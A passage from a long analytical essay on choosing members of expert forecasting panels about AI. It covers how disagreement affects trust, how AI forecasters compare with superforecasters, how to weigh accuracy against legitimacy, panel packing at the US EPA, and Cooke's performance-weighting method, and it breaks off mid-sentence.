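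Disagreement between experts seems to do more harm than numerical uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that numerical error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none, while expert disagreement tended to have negative ones. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty on the Processing of Climate Models Projections*, compared the two directly by showing participants experts' forecasts of sea-level rise that were precise but conflicting, vague but in agreement, or both vague and conflicting. Participants rated the precise but conflicting forecasts least favourably.

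How much a disagreement lowers trust also depends on who disagrees. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 320 people. Each participant read 16 short news stories in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. In all three experiments, participants trusted the first scientist less if the critic worked in the relevant field. Among the students in the first experiment, the critic's expertise made a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, while whether the critic had a vested interest made a difference of only 0.15.

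Panel members are usually relevant experts, so readers probably take their dissent seriously. If a computer scientist disputes the panel's forecast of AI capabilities, readers may lose more trust in her colleagues than if a historian disputes it. But every story in these experiments contained a critic, so the results don't show how much disagreement lowers trust compared with unanimity. The claims were also politically neutral, including one about how high birds fly on moonlit nights.

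A diverse panel could lose the trust gained from its make-up if its members visibly disagree. The UN investigators in Chow and Han's experiment delivered a single finding, so the experiment showed a benefit from diversity only for a panel that appeared united. If the benefit of a mixed panel is only a tenth of a standard deviation, as it might be for the British panels that Zenklusen and colleagues studied, even a mild negative reaction to open disagreement would cancel it. But none of these experiments varied a panel's make-up and its disagreement together. Readers might forgive disagreement more easily in a panel that they expect to contain different views, or they might decide that the organiser had chosen people who cause conflict.

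Van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise earlier surveys in which people with less education were more likely to attribute scientists' disagreements to incompetence, and people with more education to complexity, chance or bias. A panel could try to avoid seeming incompetent by explaining in a sentence or two why its members disagree, although this is untested.

Presenting a dispute as a range can mislead readers, though an organiser who knows this research may be tempted to do it every time. For the ten-member panel, she could truthfully report an 80% chance that the share will be between 12% and 38%. Most readers would presumably think a value somewhere in the middle was most likely. But the pool gives only a 5% chance to an outcome between 27% and 33%, because eight members expect about 18% and two expect about 38%. The range might protect the panel's perceived legitimacy, but it would leave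 readers with a belief that no member holds. Reporting the two groups' forecasts as well would correct that belief but could reduce trust.

### One figure, several or none

Some specialists think panels shouldn't combine such forecasts at all. David Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that combining them is rarely appropriate, because the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is right. In the ten-member pool, the 38% forecast has a fifth of the weight because the organiser happened to find two people who believe it. If she had found eight, it would have had half the weight and the mean would have been 28%, without any new evidence about AI.

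Granger Morgan took a similar position in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). When experts have different models of how the world works, he recommends running the policy analysis separately with each expert's forecast to see whether the disagreement changes the decision. Sometimes the decision stays the same. If a retraining scheme is worthwhile whenever AI assists with more than 10% of work hours, the forecasts of both the original eight and the newcomers support it, and the ministry can ignore their dispute.

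AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares projections of AI's economic effects by two leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek, that differ 25-fold. The mean of the two would be 13 times the lower projection, a figure neither economist would defend. AI Frontiers attributes the gap to disagreement over whether AI's current limitations are permanent. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, however, found that economists disagree mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. If a panel published only a combined figure, readers could not tell which of these two questions its members disagreed about.

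The usual reply is that somebody will combine the forecasts anyway. A ministry has one training budget, and if the panel won't give it a single forecast, officials will take a rough average of their own or pick the expert they already agreed with. There is some evidence that readers combine forecasts badly. When Benjamin and Budescu's participants saw forecasts that were both vague and conflicting, they gave narrower ranges than the experts' forecasts justified. A panel that combines its own forecasts at least uses a published rule that critics can check. Krüger adds the mathematical point that, measured by the Brier score and related scores, no distribution is closer on average to the members' distributions than the pool is. The pool is therefore a fair summary of the panel, but that doesn't answer Keith's complaint about who is on the panel.

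Publishing a median for each group works if group membership explains the disagreement, but in LEAP it doesn't. The four professions' medians are so similar that publishing them alone would suggest a consensus, even though a quarter of the experts expect AI to assist with 9% of work hours or less and another quarter expect 30% or more. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. If the ten-member panel had five members from each of two professions, with one of the newcomers in each group, both medians would stay close to 18%. Grouping members by their reasons would reveal more, but someone would have to read and sort the reasons, and the members might dispute the result.

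The choice matters most when a decision depends on how likely an extreme outcome is. Suppose the ministry needs a much larger scheme if AI assists with more than 25% of work hours, and should start preparing if the chance of that is at least 20%. The original eight members put the chance at 8%, and the newcomers are almost certain it will happen. The panel's mean forecast of 22% of work hours is below the 25% line, which suggests no preparation is needed. But the pooled distribution gives a 26% chance of crossing that line, so an official who reads the whole distribution would prepare. This is a strong reason to publish more than a mean or median.

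It is also where Keith's objection has most force. With only one newcomer, the pooled forecast would be 18%, and the ministry would do nothing. The decision would therefore depend on whether a second person with the same opinion accepted the organiser's invitation. A panel in this position can still publish the 26%, but it should print the 8% and the newcomers' near-certainty beside it, so the ministry can see that its decision depends on how much weight two people deserve.

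## Human panels once AI systems forecast as well

By late 2026, an organiser who wanted an accurate forecast could get one from an AI system as well as from people. Two ongoing tests both found the best systems roughly as accurate as skilled human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the tests, ForecastBench. Half of a system's score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and statistics such as share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the Institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several language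 models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters scored 68.9 on ForecastBench's index, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone who answers 50% to every question would score 50, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, and 62.8 to about 0.138.

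The forecasting site Metaculus runs the other test, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes with a team of ten AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / Pros' probability for it),

so a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average for each season:

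| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the Pros gave 70% to what actually happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. The summer gap isn't statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the bots and the Pros may be equally accurate. But that p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap could be as large as 6 points in either direction.

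Metaculus picked the spring bot team by its results on separate questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect the choice. The Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, which the bots could not see. Individual Pros still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer.

### What the comparisons leave out

ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the AI systems have been answering different questions than the superforecasters did. The Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

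Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises two further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the result. The first objection is that some market questions can be answered by looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The second is that AI systems may be copying market prices, as GPT-4.5 apparently did, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying can't explain every good result, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that scored 0.085 on ForecastBench's market questions without access to prices, while the prices scored 0.096.

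The larger problem for AI panels is that the evidence comes mostly from short-term questions. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench are mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Matching human forecasters on these questions is weak evidence of how well AI systems can forecast 2040, for the same reasons that a person's short-run record is weak evidence of how well they can.

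Conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, are another weakness of AI systems. LEAP's ninth wave included some of these questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he consulted thought that AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

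Policymakers usually want to know what a decision would cause, which is harder still to forecast. A forecaster might correctly say that unemployment will probably be high if a government passes a law restricting AI, but only because governments tend to pass such laws when jobs are already disappearing. The Institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point after changing a single decision.

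### What a human member has to add

If a ministry can get a software forecast for almost nothing, then under the accuracy rationale a human candidate has to improve on that forecast, or on whatever mix of human and machine forecasts the ministry already uses.

Let the software's typical error be m, the candidate's be h, and the correlation between their errors be ρ. If the ministry gives the candidate's forecast a weight of w and the software's the rest, the expected squared error is

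(1 − w)²·m² + 2w(1 − w)·ρmh + w²·h².

When w is very small, the combined forecast's mean squared error differs from the software's own m² by about 2w(ρmh − m²). Giving the candidate some weight therefore helps exactly when ρh is less than m. Suppose the software typically misses by 10 points. The prominent economist, who misses by 12 with a correlation of 0.9, should get no weight, because 0.9 × 12 is 10.8, which is more than 10. The hobbyist, who misses by 20 with a correlation of 0.3, should get some, because 0.3 × 20 is 6.

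A human panel can still improve on a software forecast that is equally accurate, as long as their errors aren't perfectly correlated. Averaging the two reduces the expected squared error by (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The reduction is 10% at a correlation of 0.8 and 5% at 0.9. Whether that justifies the expense depends on the decision. Three hundred experts at LEAP's flat fee cost $50,000 a wave, and Alexander says that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

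The ministry might get the same improvement more cheaply by adding a second AI system, provided its errors differ from the first system's.

### How much AI forecasters differ

Three AI models from three companies can be nearly the same forecaster. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 events that had already resolved, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro says this makes the three equivalent to about 1.3 independent models, but the formula for the effective number of forecasts gives

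3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18.

Averaging all three would reduce a typical model's squared error by only about 15%.

Spiro contrasts the models' error correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds, which probably exaggerates the difference. Some correlation is unavoidable when researchers measure errors against yes-or-no outcomes. If an event with a 70% chance doesn't happen, everyone who sensibly said 70% is wrong in the same direction. Metaculus users' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.084 on these questions. If that error came entirely from chance, the models would have a correlation of about 0.5 from chance alone. The US economists' correlations of roughly 0.6 and 0.8 are also much closer to 0.77 than the human crowds' are.

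Spiro's models were older and couldn't search the web. Newer models may be even more alike, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found higher error correlations among more capable models.

Asking the same system repeatedly adds even less. *AIA Forecaster* found that averaging ten of its system's forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. This improvement of less than 4% implies a correlation of about 0.96 between the errors of any two runs.

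Adding many different bots can make a forecast worse. In Metaculus's summer season, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the 70% example, the full team would have given the actual outcome only 62%. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. Metaculus takes the median of a team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, but this doesn't correct for weak forecasters when they are the majority.

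The best combinations of AI forecasts, like those of human forecasts, balance accuracy against difference. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried all 101 permitted ways of drawing five forecasts from five models on 113 questions. The winning team had two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts were unlike the others'. Excluding it lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

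These differences are small. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, avoided that problem by using 160 older questions to set weights for 15 models and 94 newer ones to test the weights. The weighted combination beat every individual model.

Douven also shows how easily old questions can make AI look more accurate than it is. The larger models seemed 35.8% more accurate than the smaller ones, but only 8.9% more accurate on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Without web search, the models were also still much less accurate than the prediction market.

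### The case for keeping people only for legitimacy

If software eventually matches the best human panels on every kind of question, paying people to forecast would arguably no longer improve accuracy. But citizens and officials might still reject a forecast from a computer and accept the same forecast from people they recognise. Acceptance would then be the main reason to include people on a panel, and organisers should choose members whose forecasts citizens and officials are likely to accept.

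The argument moves too quickly from equal accuracy to no gain in accuracy, because people's errors may differ from the machines'. *AIA Forecaster* offers a direct test by combining its system with prediction-market prices, which mostly reflect human judgment. These are the Brier scores:

| Questions | AI system | Market price | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
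| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On heavily traded markets, combining the AI system's forecast with the market price was more accurate than using either alone. On ForecastBench, adding the market price made the AI system's forecast slightly worse. The weights in the two combinations imply an error correlation of about 0.8 in both cases, so the results differed mainly because of the relative accuracy of the two sources. A human forecast that differs somewhat from the AI system's improves the combination when it is about as accurate, but adds very little when it is much less accurate.

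Other studies have also given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes research by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of either kind. The people were less accurate individually but more varied. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), however, combining the best human judge of business ventures with the best model did worse than the model alone. This comparison is demanding because nobody could be sure beforehand which model would be best.

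The evidence most favourable to human forecasters comes from *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the vendor Vaticinus. It finds that superforecasters contributed at least ten times as much information beyond market prices as leading models did, but it is based on 25 rounds of machine forecasts and only one of human forecasts.

Human errors may also become more like the machines'. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI for research and to supplement their analysis. A panel whose members all consult the same model might look diverse but repeat that model's mistakes. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch and found no significant effect, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

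Human and AI forecasters have already made the same mistake about AI progress. The top forecasters in both groups gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved in 2026, so averaging their forecasts would not have corrected the error. Someone like Mayland, who took Hassabis's remark seriously, might have helped. But AI systems can find public remarks too, so a human member's lasting advantage would have to come from private knowledge or better judgment about what such remarks mean.

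People also have to choose the questions, which involves value judgements that accuracy can't settle. ForecastBench's templates show that software can produce questions in bulk, but someone still has to decide whether a ministry needs forecasts of wages, accidents or military uses. This is an important role for people, but it doesn't require them to be forecasters on the panel.

Harford gives a reason not to leave forecasting entirely to software. Forecasting can be valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, which they don't do if they only read the result. De Neufville is more optimistic about software because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and an AI system can answer those follow-up questions. Human panels are usually too slow and expensive to explore many alternatives. An official could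 also use the AI system to prepare for a discussion with a human panel.

ForecastBench's ageing human baseline suggests another accuracy-based reason to keep human panels. Without new human forecasts, nobody can tell whether AI systems still match people, especially on new kinds of question. But a small group of skilled forecasters could provide that check by answering a sample of the questions, and the group would not need to be socially or professionally balanced.

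### Would people accept a machine's forecast?

The legitimacy argument also depends on people trusting a human panel more than software. ForecastBench and FutureEval measure only accuracy, and there seems to be no published survey of whether the public or officials would accept machine forecasts about AI. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts of any kind, which is consistent with US intelligence agencies neglecting their own prediction market. If officials ignore human crowds as well, replacing people with software or adding more people to a panel might make little difference to acceptance.

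Forecasts about AI raise a particular problem because the companies that build the forecasting systems have a stake in the results. The systems that the Institute ranks as level with superforecasters include ones from xAI and Google DeepMind. If a government used one of them to estimate the risks of AI before deciding how to regulate it, a critic could reasonably ask who had checked the estimates for bias. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power, warning that the surest way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there".

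Including people on the panel wouldn't automatically answer that critic. LEAP also gives people from the AI industry a quarter of its experts' weight. If an organiser published the software's forecast and kept human members only to reassure the public, the panel might seem more legitimate than it was. Members could provide a safeguard only if they could question the forecast, publish their own and explain any difference.

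The Forecasting Research Institute could test acceptance in a revision experiment with LEAP's public sample. It would pick a question on which the experts and a leading AI system gave the same figure, then tell half the participants that the figure came from the experts and the other half that it came from the system.

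## Choosing members when trust and accuracy pull apart

Suppose an organiser has recruited ten accurate forecasters, and a ministry may use their mean forecast to set a retraining budget. Much of the public distrusts the panel. Adding two candidates from the distrustful part of the public would make people more willing to accept the panel, but it would also widen the spread of forecasts and make the mean less accurate.

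A simple model puts a price on the trust they would bring. A panel's worth is the chance that decision-makers use its forecast, multiplied by how much better their decisions then are than the ones they would have made without it. Panel A is the ten forecasters alone. Its forecast is worth 100 to the ministry, which will use it 30% of the time. Panel B adds the two candidates. Its forecast is worth only 85, but the ministry will use it 45% of the time:

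Panel A: 0.30 × 100 = 30

Panel B: 0.45 × 85 = 38.25

So the candidates should join. In general, if u is the chance of use, v is the value and both values are positive, panel B is better when

u(B) / u(A) > v(A) / v(B).

Here the right-hand side is 100/85, or 1.18, so the candidates must raise the chance of use from 30% to more than 35.3%.

Because only the proportional rise in use matters, a small absolute rise can justify a large loss of accuracy if hardly anyone uses the forecast now. A rise from 2% to 3% would justify giving up a third of the forecast's value, though neither panel would then be worth much. In Chow and Han's experiment, about 28% more people trusted the fully mixed UN panel than the all-white, all-male one. If use rose in the same proportion, an organiser could give up as much as 22% of the forecast's value, but nobody has measured whether use rises that much.

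The values of 100 and 85 can come from the panels' errors. Suppose the ministry's losses grow with the square of the forecast's error, and its own guesses typically miss by 14.1 points, an expected squared error of 200. The ten forecasters' mean typically misses by 10 points, or 100 when squared, so using it saves 100. The average of the two candidates' forecasts typically misses by 20 points, and its errors have a correlation of 0.62 with the ten's. With equal weight for all twelve members, the expected squared error is

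(10² × 100 + 2 × 10 × 2 × 124 + 2² × 400) / 12² = 115,

where 124 is 0.62 × 10 × 20. Using panel B's forecast therefore saves 85.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the ministry's own guesses are. If they typically missed by 12 points, the two panels would be worth about the same. If they missed by 10.5, perhaps because the ministry already had good forecasting software, panel A's forecast would still save 10, but panel B's would lose 5. Greater trust in panel B would then do more harm, because the ministry would be more likely to use its forecast. A 45% chance of use gives an expected loss of 2.25, and a 90% chance gives 4.5. Legitimacy cannot make up for poor accuracy in this model because it only changes the chance that a forecast is used.

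### Objections to pricing trust

Someone who believes that the people affected by AI deserve a place on the panel will reject the calculation. For her, normative legitimacy is a matter of justice rather than a way to get officials to read a forecast, so these people should have seats even if including them leaves the chance of use at 30%. By Estlund's reasoning, this objection is strong when a forecast triggers a law and much weaker when a panel only gives advice. The organiser can partly accommodate it by first ruling out unacceptable panels and then using the model to choose among the rest.

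A more practical difficulty is predicting whether officials will use a forecast. The people who built the US intelligence agencies' prediction market presumably didn't expect analysts to ignore it. If officials ignore forecasts mainly because they don't fit any decision, adding the two candidates might raise the chance of use to only 32%, and panel B would be worth 27. The organiser can eventually check accuracy against outcomes, but her figure for use is a guess, and anyone who wants the candidates on the panel can choose a guess that justifies including them. She could at least write down her estimate beforehand and later count the decisions that drew on the forecast.

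The organiser may also overrate her own forecasters, in which case she will overestimate the good it would do if more people believed them. If both panels' squared errors are really 55 higher than she thinks, the values fall from 100 and 85 to 45 and 30, and panel B's advantage disappears. This is a realistic worry, because both experts and superforecasters did badly on AI in the 2022 tournament.

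But she may be too pessimistic about the candidates. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of the ten, instead of 0.62, the panel of twelve has an expected squared error of 97, slightly better than the ten alone. In that case trust and accuracy don't conflict, so she should test the candidates before assuming a conflict.

### The publicity test

If panel B would lose readers' trust by disclosing that two of its twelve members are there only to win that trust, then the trust depended on readers not knowing why the two were included. Disclosing a different reason might do no damage, for example that the two know local employers whom the other ten had never spoken to.

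This publicity test can expose trust that an organiser keeps only by hiding her reasons. Passing it doesn't make a panel accurate, since people can trust a panel that is open about its reasons but forecasts badly. A loss of trust also doesn't always count against the organiser. Some readers would think less of a panel that announced it had picked unknown hobbyists for their scores, although that is a good reason to pick them.

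The reasons she gives also affect the people she invites. *The business case for diversity backfires* (2022) reports experiments on how people react to an organisation's stated reason for valuing diversity. LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and engineering, and African American students expected to feel less at home in an organisation that justified diversity by its effect on performance than in one that called it the right thing to do. The African American students also expected to feel less at home after reading the performance argument than after reading a control text.

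These participants were judging employers, and people might react less strongly to a panel that asks for an hour a month. Still, the finding is a problem for the accuracy rationale, because that is also an argument about performance. An organiser may avoid the problem by telling a candidate what she personally knows that the panel's other members don't, instead of what people like her contribute, but the experiments didn't test that.

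A related danger is tokenism, where a member is visible but has no influence. She lends her reputation to a forecast she couldn't change, and if it turns out badly, people who trusted the panel because of her may blame her. Having only a small effect on the aggregate doesn't make someone a token, since that is true of every member of a panel of hundreds. But if the organiser trims outlying forecasts, publishes only a median and has already fixed the questions, the two candidates may be unable to affect anything. Before inviting them, the organiser should be able to name at least one way they could affect what the panel publishes, even if only by adding a dissent.

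### Packing a panel in the name of balance

Packing a panel means choosing members for the conclusion they will reach. It is easy to justify as "balance", because almost any change in membership makes a panel more balanced in some respect. The US Environmental Protection Agency's advisory boards show how hard it can be to tell packing from balancing.

In October 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred people who held the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees, except those from state, tribal and local governments. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) justified the change as a way to make members independent of the agency. By EPA's count, members of three committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. The directive also called for more state, tribal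 and local officials, members from under-represented regions, and "fresh perspectives".

The boards' membership changed quickly. Behrens (2019), in *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee*, reports that academics' share fell from 77% to 50% on the Science Advisory Board and from 65% to 20% on the Board of Scientific Counselors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that sued over the policy, calculated that industry's share of the Science Advisory Board rose from 6% in 2017 to 22% in 2020.

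At a congressional hearing in 2019, the Republican Ralph Norman defended the changes, saying that a panel with over three-quarters of its members from one stakeholder group hadn't been balanced. The Democrat Mikie Sherrill replied that the policy still admitted people paid by the industries the agency regulates. Thomas Burke, who had served on both boards, thought the debate confused policymaking with scientific peer review. He said stakeholders should have a large role in policy, but peer review needs expertise and the right disciplines.

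Academics dominated the board, as Norman said, but they don't necessarily share a point of view. The one-sided rule on conflicts of interest and the missing paperwork are better evidence of packing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the files for 20 appointments to two committees contained no staff explanation of why these candidates were the best choice. In *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), GAO recommended that officials record such reasons in future, and the EPA disagreed. Its managers had considered the whole list of nominees, which they called "a more robust process". None of this proves that Pruitt chose members for their conclusions, and GAO did not assess whether the boards' advice changed.

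A federal court struck down the grant rule in April 2020. The EPA didn't appeal, but the members appointed under the rule stayed. In March 2021, the next administration dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee and promised "a balanced group of experts" (EPA, 2021). In January 2025, the following administration dismissed the replacements, some of whom had two or three years left in their terms, according to Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* E&E News' *‘Do what y’all need to do’* notes that Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, had recommended resetting the boards to make room for "a diversity of scientific viewpoints".

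The EPA's new advisory boards differ in how many academics they include. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that the clean air committee named in March 2026 has no academic researchers. The Science Advisory Board named a month later has 21 academics and five industry representatives among its 37 new members, according to *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

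Mondaq's *EPA Again Reconstitutes the SAB and CASAC* suggests that politicians fight over the clean air committee because courts give its recommendations so much weight. The use-times-value model supports this explanation, since the more decision-makers rely on a panel, the more someone gains by controlling its membership. An organiser who wins trust for her panel should therefore expect people to try to pack it.

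Public opinion may not stop them, because survey participants found industry-dominated EPA boards as legitimate as other boards. The organiser can publish her selection rule before she has any names, treat all funding sources alike and record her reasons for each choice. Drawing members at random from those who qualify, as LEAP did with think-tank researchers, would leave even less room for favouritism. A forecasting panel's scores also offer some protection, but only on questions that resolve in time.

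### Five rules for the same two candidates

The organiser with ten accurate forecasters has at least five options:

| Rule | What happens to the two candidates |
|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | She turns them away. |
| Diversity among the equally accurate | She turns them away and looks for better forecasters from the same public. |
| Open seats with performance weights | They join, and their scores determine how much their forecasts count. |
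| Separate results | They forecast, and she publishes their forecasts beside the ten's. |
| Separate jobs | They help to choose the questions, and the ten answer them. |

Choosing on accuracy alone selects panel A, which has a worth of 30. This choice suits users who would have read the forecast anyway, and the finding that small elite crowds outperformed larger, less select ones supports it. The drawback is that the ministry ignores the forecast 70% of the time. That drawback may nearly disappear if the users are traders who already judge forecasters by their scores.

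The organiser could do better than either panel by looking for equally accurate people among the distrustful public. If she finds two such people, the forecast keeps its value of about 100, and if use rises to 45%, the panel is worth about 45. This would benefit good forecasters she would otherwise have overlooked, and the main expense would be finding them. The experiments on mixed panels suggest that trust would rise, though perhaps only slightly.

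"Equally accurate" also covers more people than it seems to, because scores are noisy. Suppose a typical member misses by 12 points, errors follow a bell curve, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6. It would then take about 17 scored questions to distinguish this member from someone who misses by 20, but about 190, or nearly three years of LEAP's questions, to distinguish her from someone who misses by 13.5. An organiser with a shorter record than that can choose whichever of those last two the public would prefer, unless she has reason to think the other's errors are less like the panel's.

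### Open seats and performance weights

An organiser can let people in and give more weight to those who forecast well, instead of deciding who may join. In the theoretical model of *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026), a group with equal weights does about as well as its average competence allows, while unequal weights can draw on the knowledge of a better-informed subgroup.

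The best-known weighting method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for questions about risks such as nuclear accidents. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each one, they usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert states her uncertainty correctly, 5% of the true answers will fall below her low figure, 45% between it and her middle figure, 45% between her middle and high figures, and 5% above her high figure. Her statistical accuracy, C, is the p-value from a test of whether her results match those shares. Her informativeness, I, is higher when her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to

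C × I,

or zero if C is below a cut-off. The organiser usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

The weights fall steeply. With 20 test questions, a perfect expert would have about one answer below her range and one above it. An expert with two on each side has a C of 0.62, but one with four on each side has a C of 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the expert with four on each side gets about a hundredth of the weight of the expert with two.

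Early comparisons were biased in favor of performance weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a set in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but the researchers had scored both with the formula and questions used to set the performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used a fairer test on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions, scored the forecasts on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

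The gain came from narrower forecasts. Statistical accuracy was lower on average with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues also still used a score from Cooke's own method. Most of the improvement in the accuracy of a single best estimate came from pooling the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their middle figures. Pooling with equal weights brought the estimate 46% closer to the truth by their measure, and adding performance weights raised this to 65%.

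They also tested whether experts differ in skill by randomly shuffling the answers within each panel. If the differences were only luck, a panel's average statistical accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This suggests that some experts are reliably better than others, which any weighting scheme requires. About three-quarters of all the experts failed the test of statistical accuracy at the conventional 5% level, which is a reason not to rely on credentials.

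Other evidence is mixed. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse. In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied the classical model to 58 experts' forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that it can help but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), weighting worsened human forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths under one method of filling in missing answers and improved them under another.

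Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that weight can become concentrated on very few experts, a problem that matters for AI panels. In simulated panels of eight, the usual cut-off put almost all the weight on one or two experts, and the forecasts scored little or no better than with equal weights on new questions. Without the cut-off, more experts kept some weight, and the forecasts scored 13% to 19% better than with equal weights. In a real study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, one of 15 experts had received 98% of the weight.

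The other problem is that the outcomes of test questions often share a cause. Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions from three real studies held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about AI benchmarks probably overlap at least as much, so a well-calibrated expert who missed one burst of progress could look badly miscalibrated and lose her weight in the panel's forecast.

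In the organiser's example, the two candidates' forecasts should ideally get no weight, because the correlation times their typical error is 0.62 × 20 = 12.4, which is more than the ten's error of 10. The mean would then stay as accurate as panel A's, and the panel would be worth more than panel B if open seats raised use above 38%. Skilled people without credentials would gain the most, since they could earn influence that no selection committee would have given them.

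It's less clear that this would satisfy the distrustful public. The arrangement passes the publicity test, because the organiser announces the rule from the start and anyone can check it. According to Hemming and colleagues, people see test questions as giving a panel legitimacy. But a critic could dismiss two members with zero weight as tokens, and under the usual cut-off most of the ten experts might have zero weight too. The method is also hard to explain, and Cooke and colleagues warn that officials who can't explain it to their superiors are unlikely to adopt it. An organiser who wants open seats should probably drop the cut-off and accept a slightly less accurate mean if that gives the candidates some weight.

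### Separate results and separate jobs

Publishing the two candidates' forecasts beside those of the ten includes their views without changing the main aggregate, much as LEAP does by reporting the public's results separately. Readers can see whether people like the two candidates expect something different, and nobody has to decide how much weight two dissenters deserve. But two people are far too few to represent a public, so the organiser would have to present the forecasts as the views of two individuals or survey a proper sample.

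The larger risk is that the ministry picks whichever figure it likes. The candidates' average forecast has an expected squared error of 400, while the ministry's own guesses have one of 200, so relying on the candidates costs the ministry 200. Suppose separate publication raises the chance of use to 45%, and a share s of that use relies on the candidates' figure. The panel is then worth

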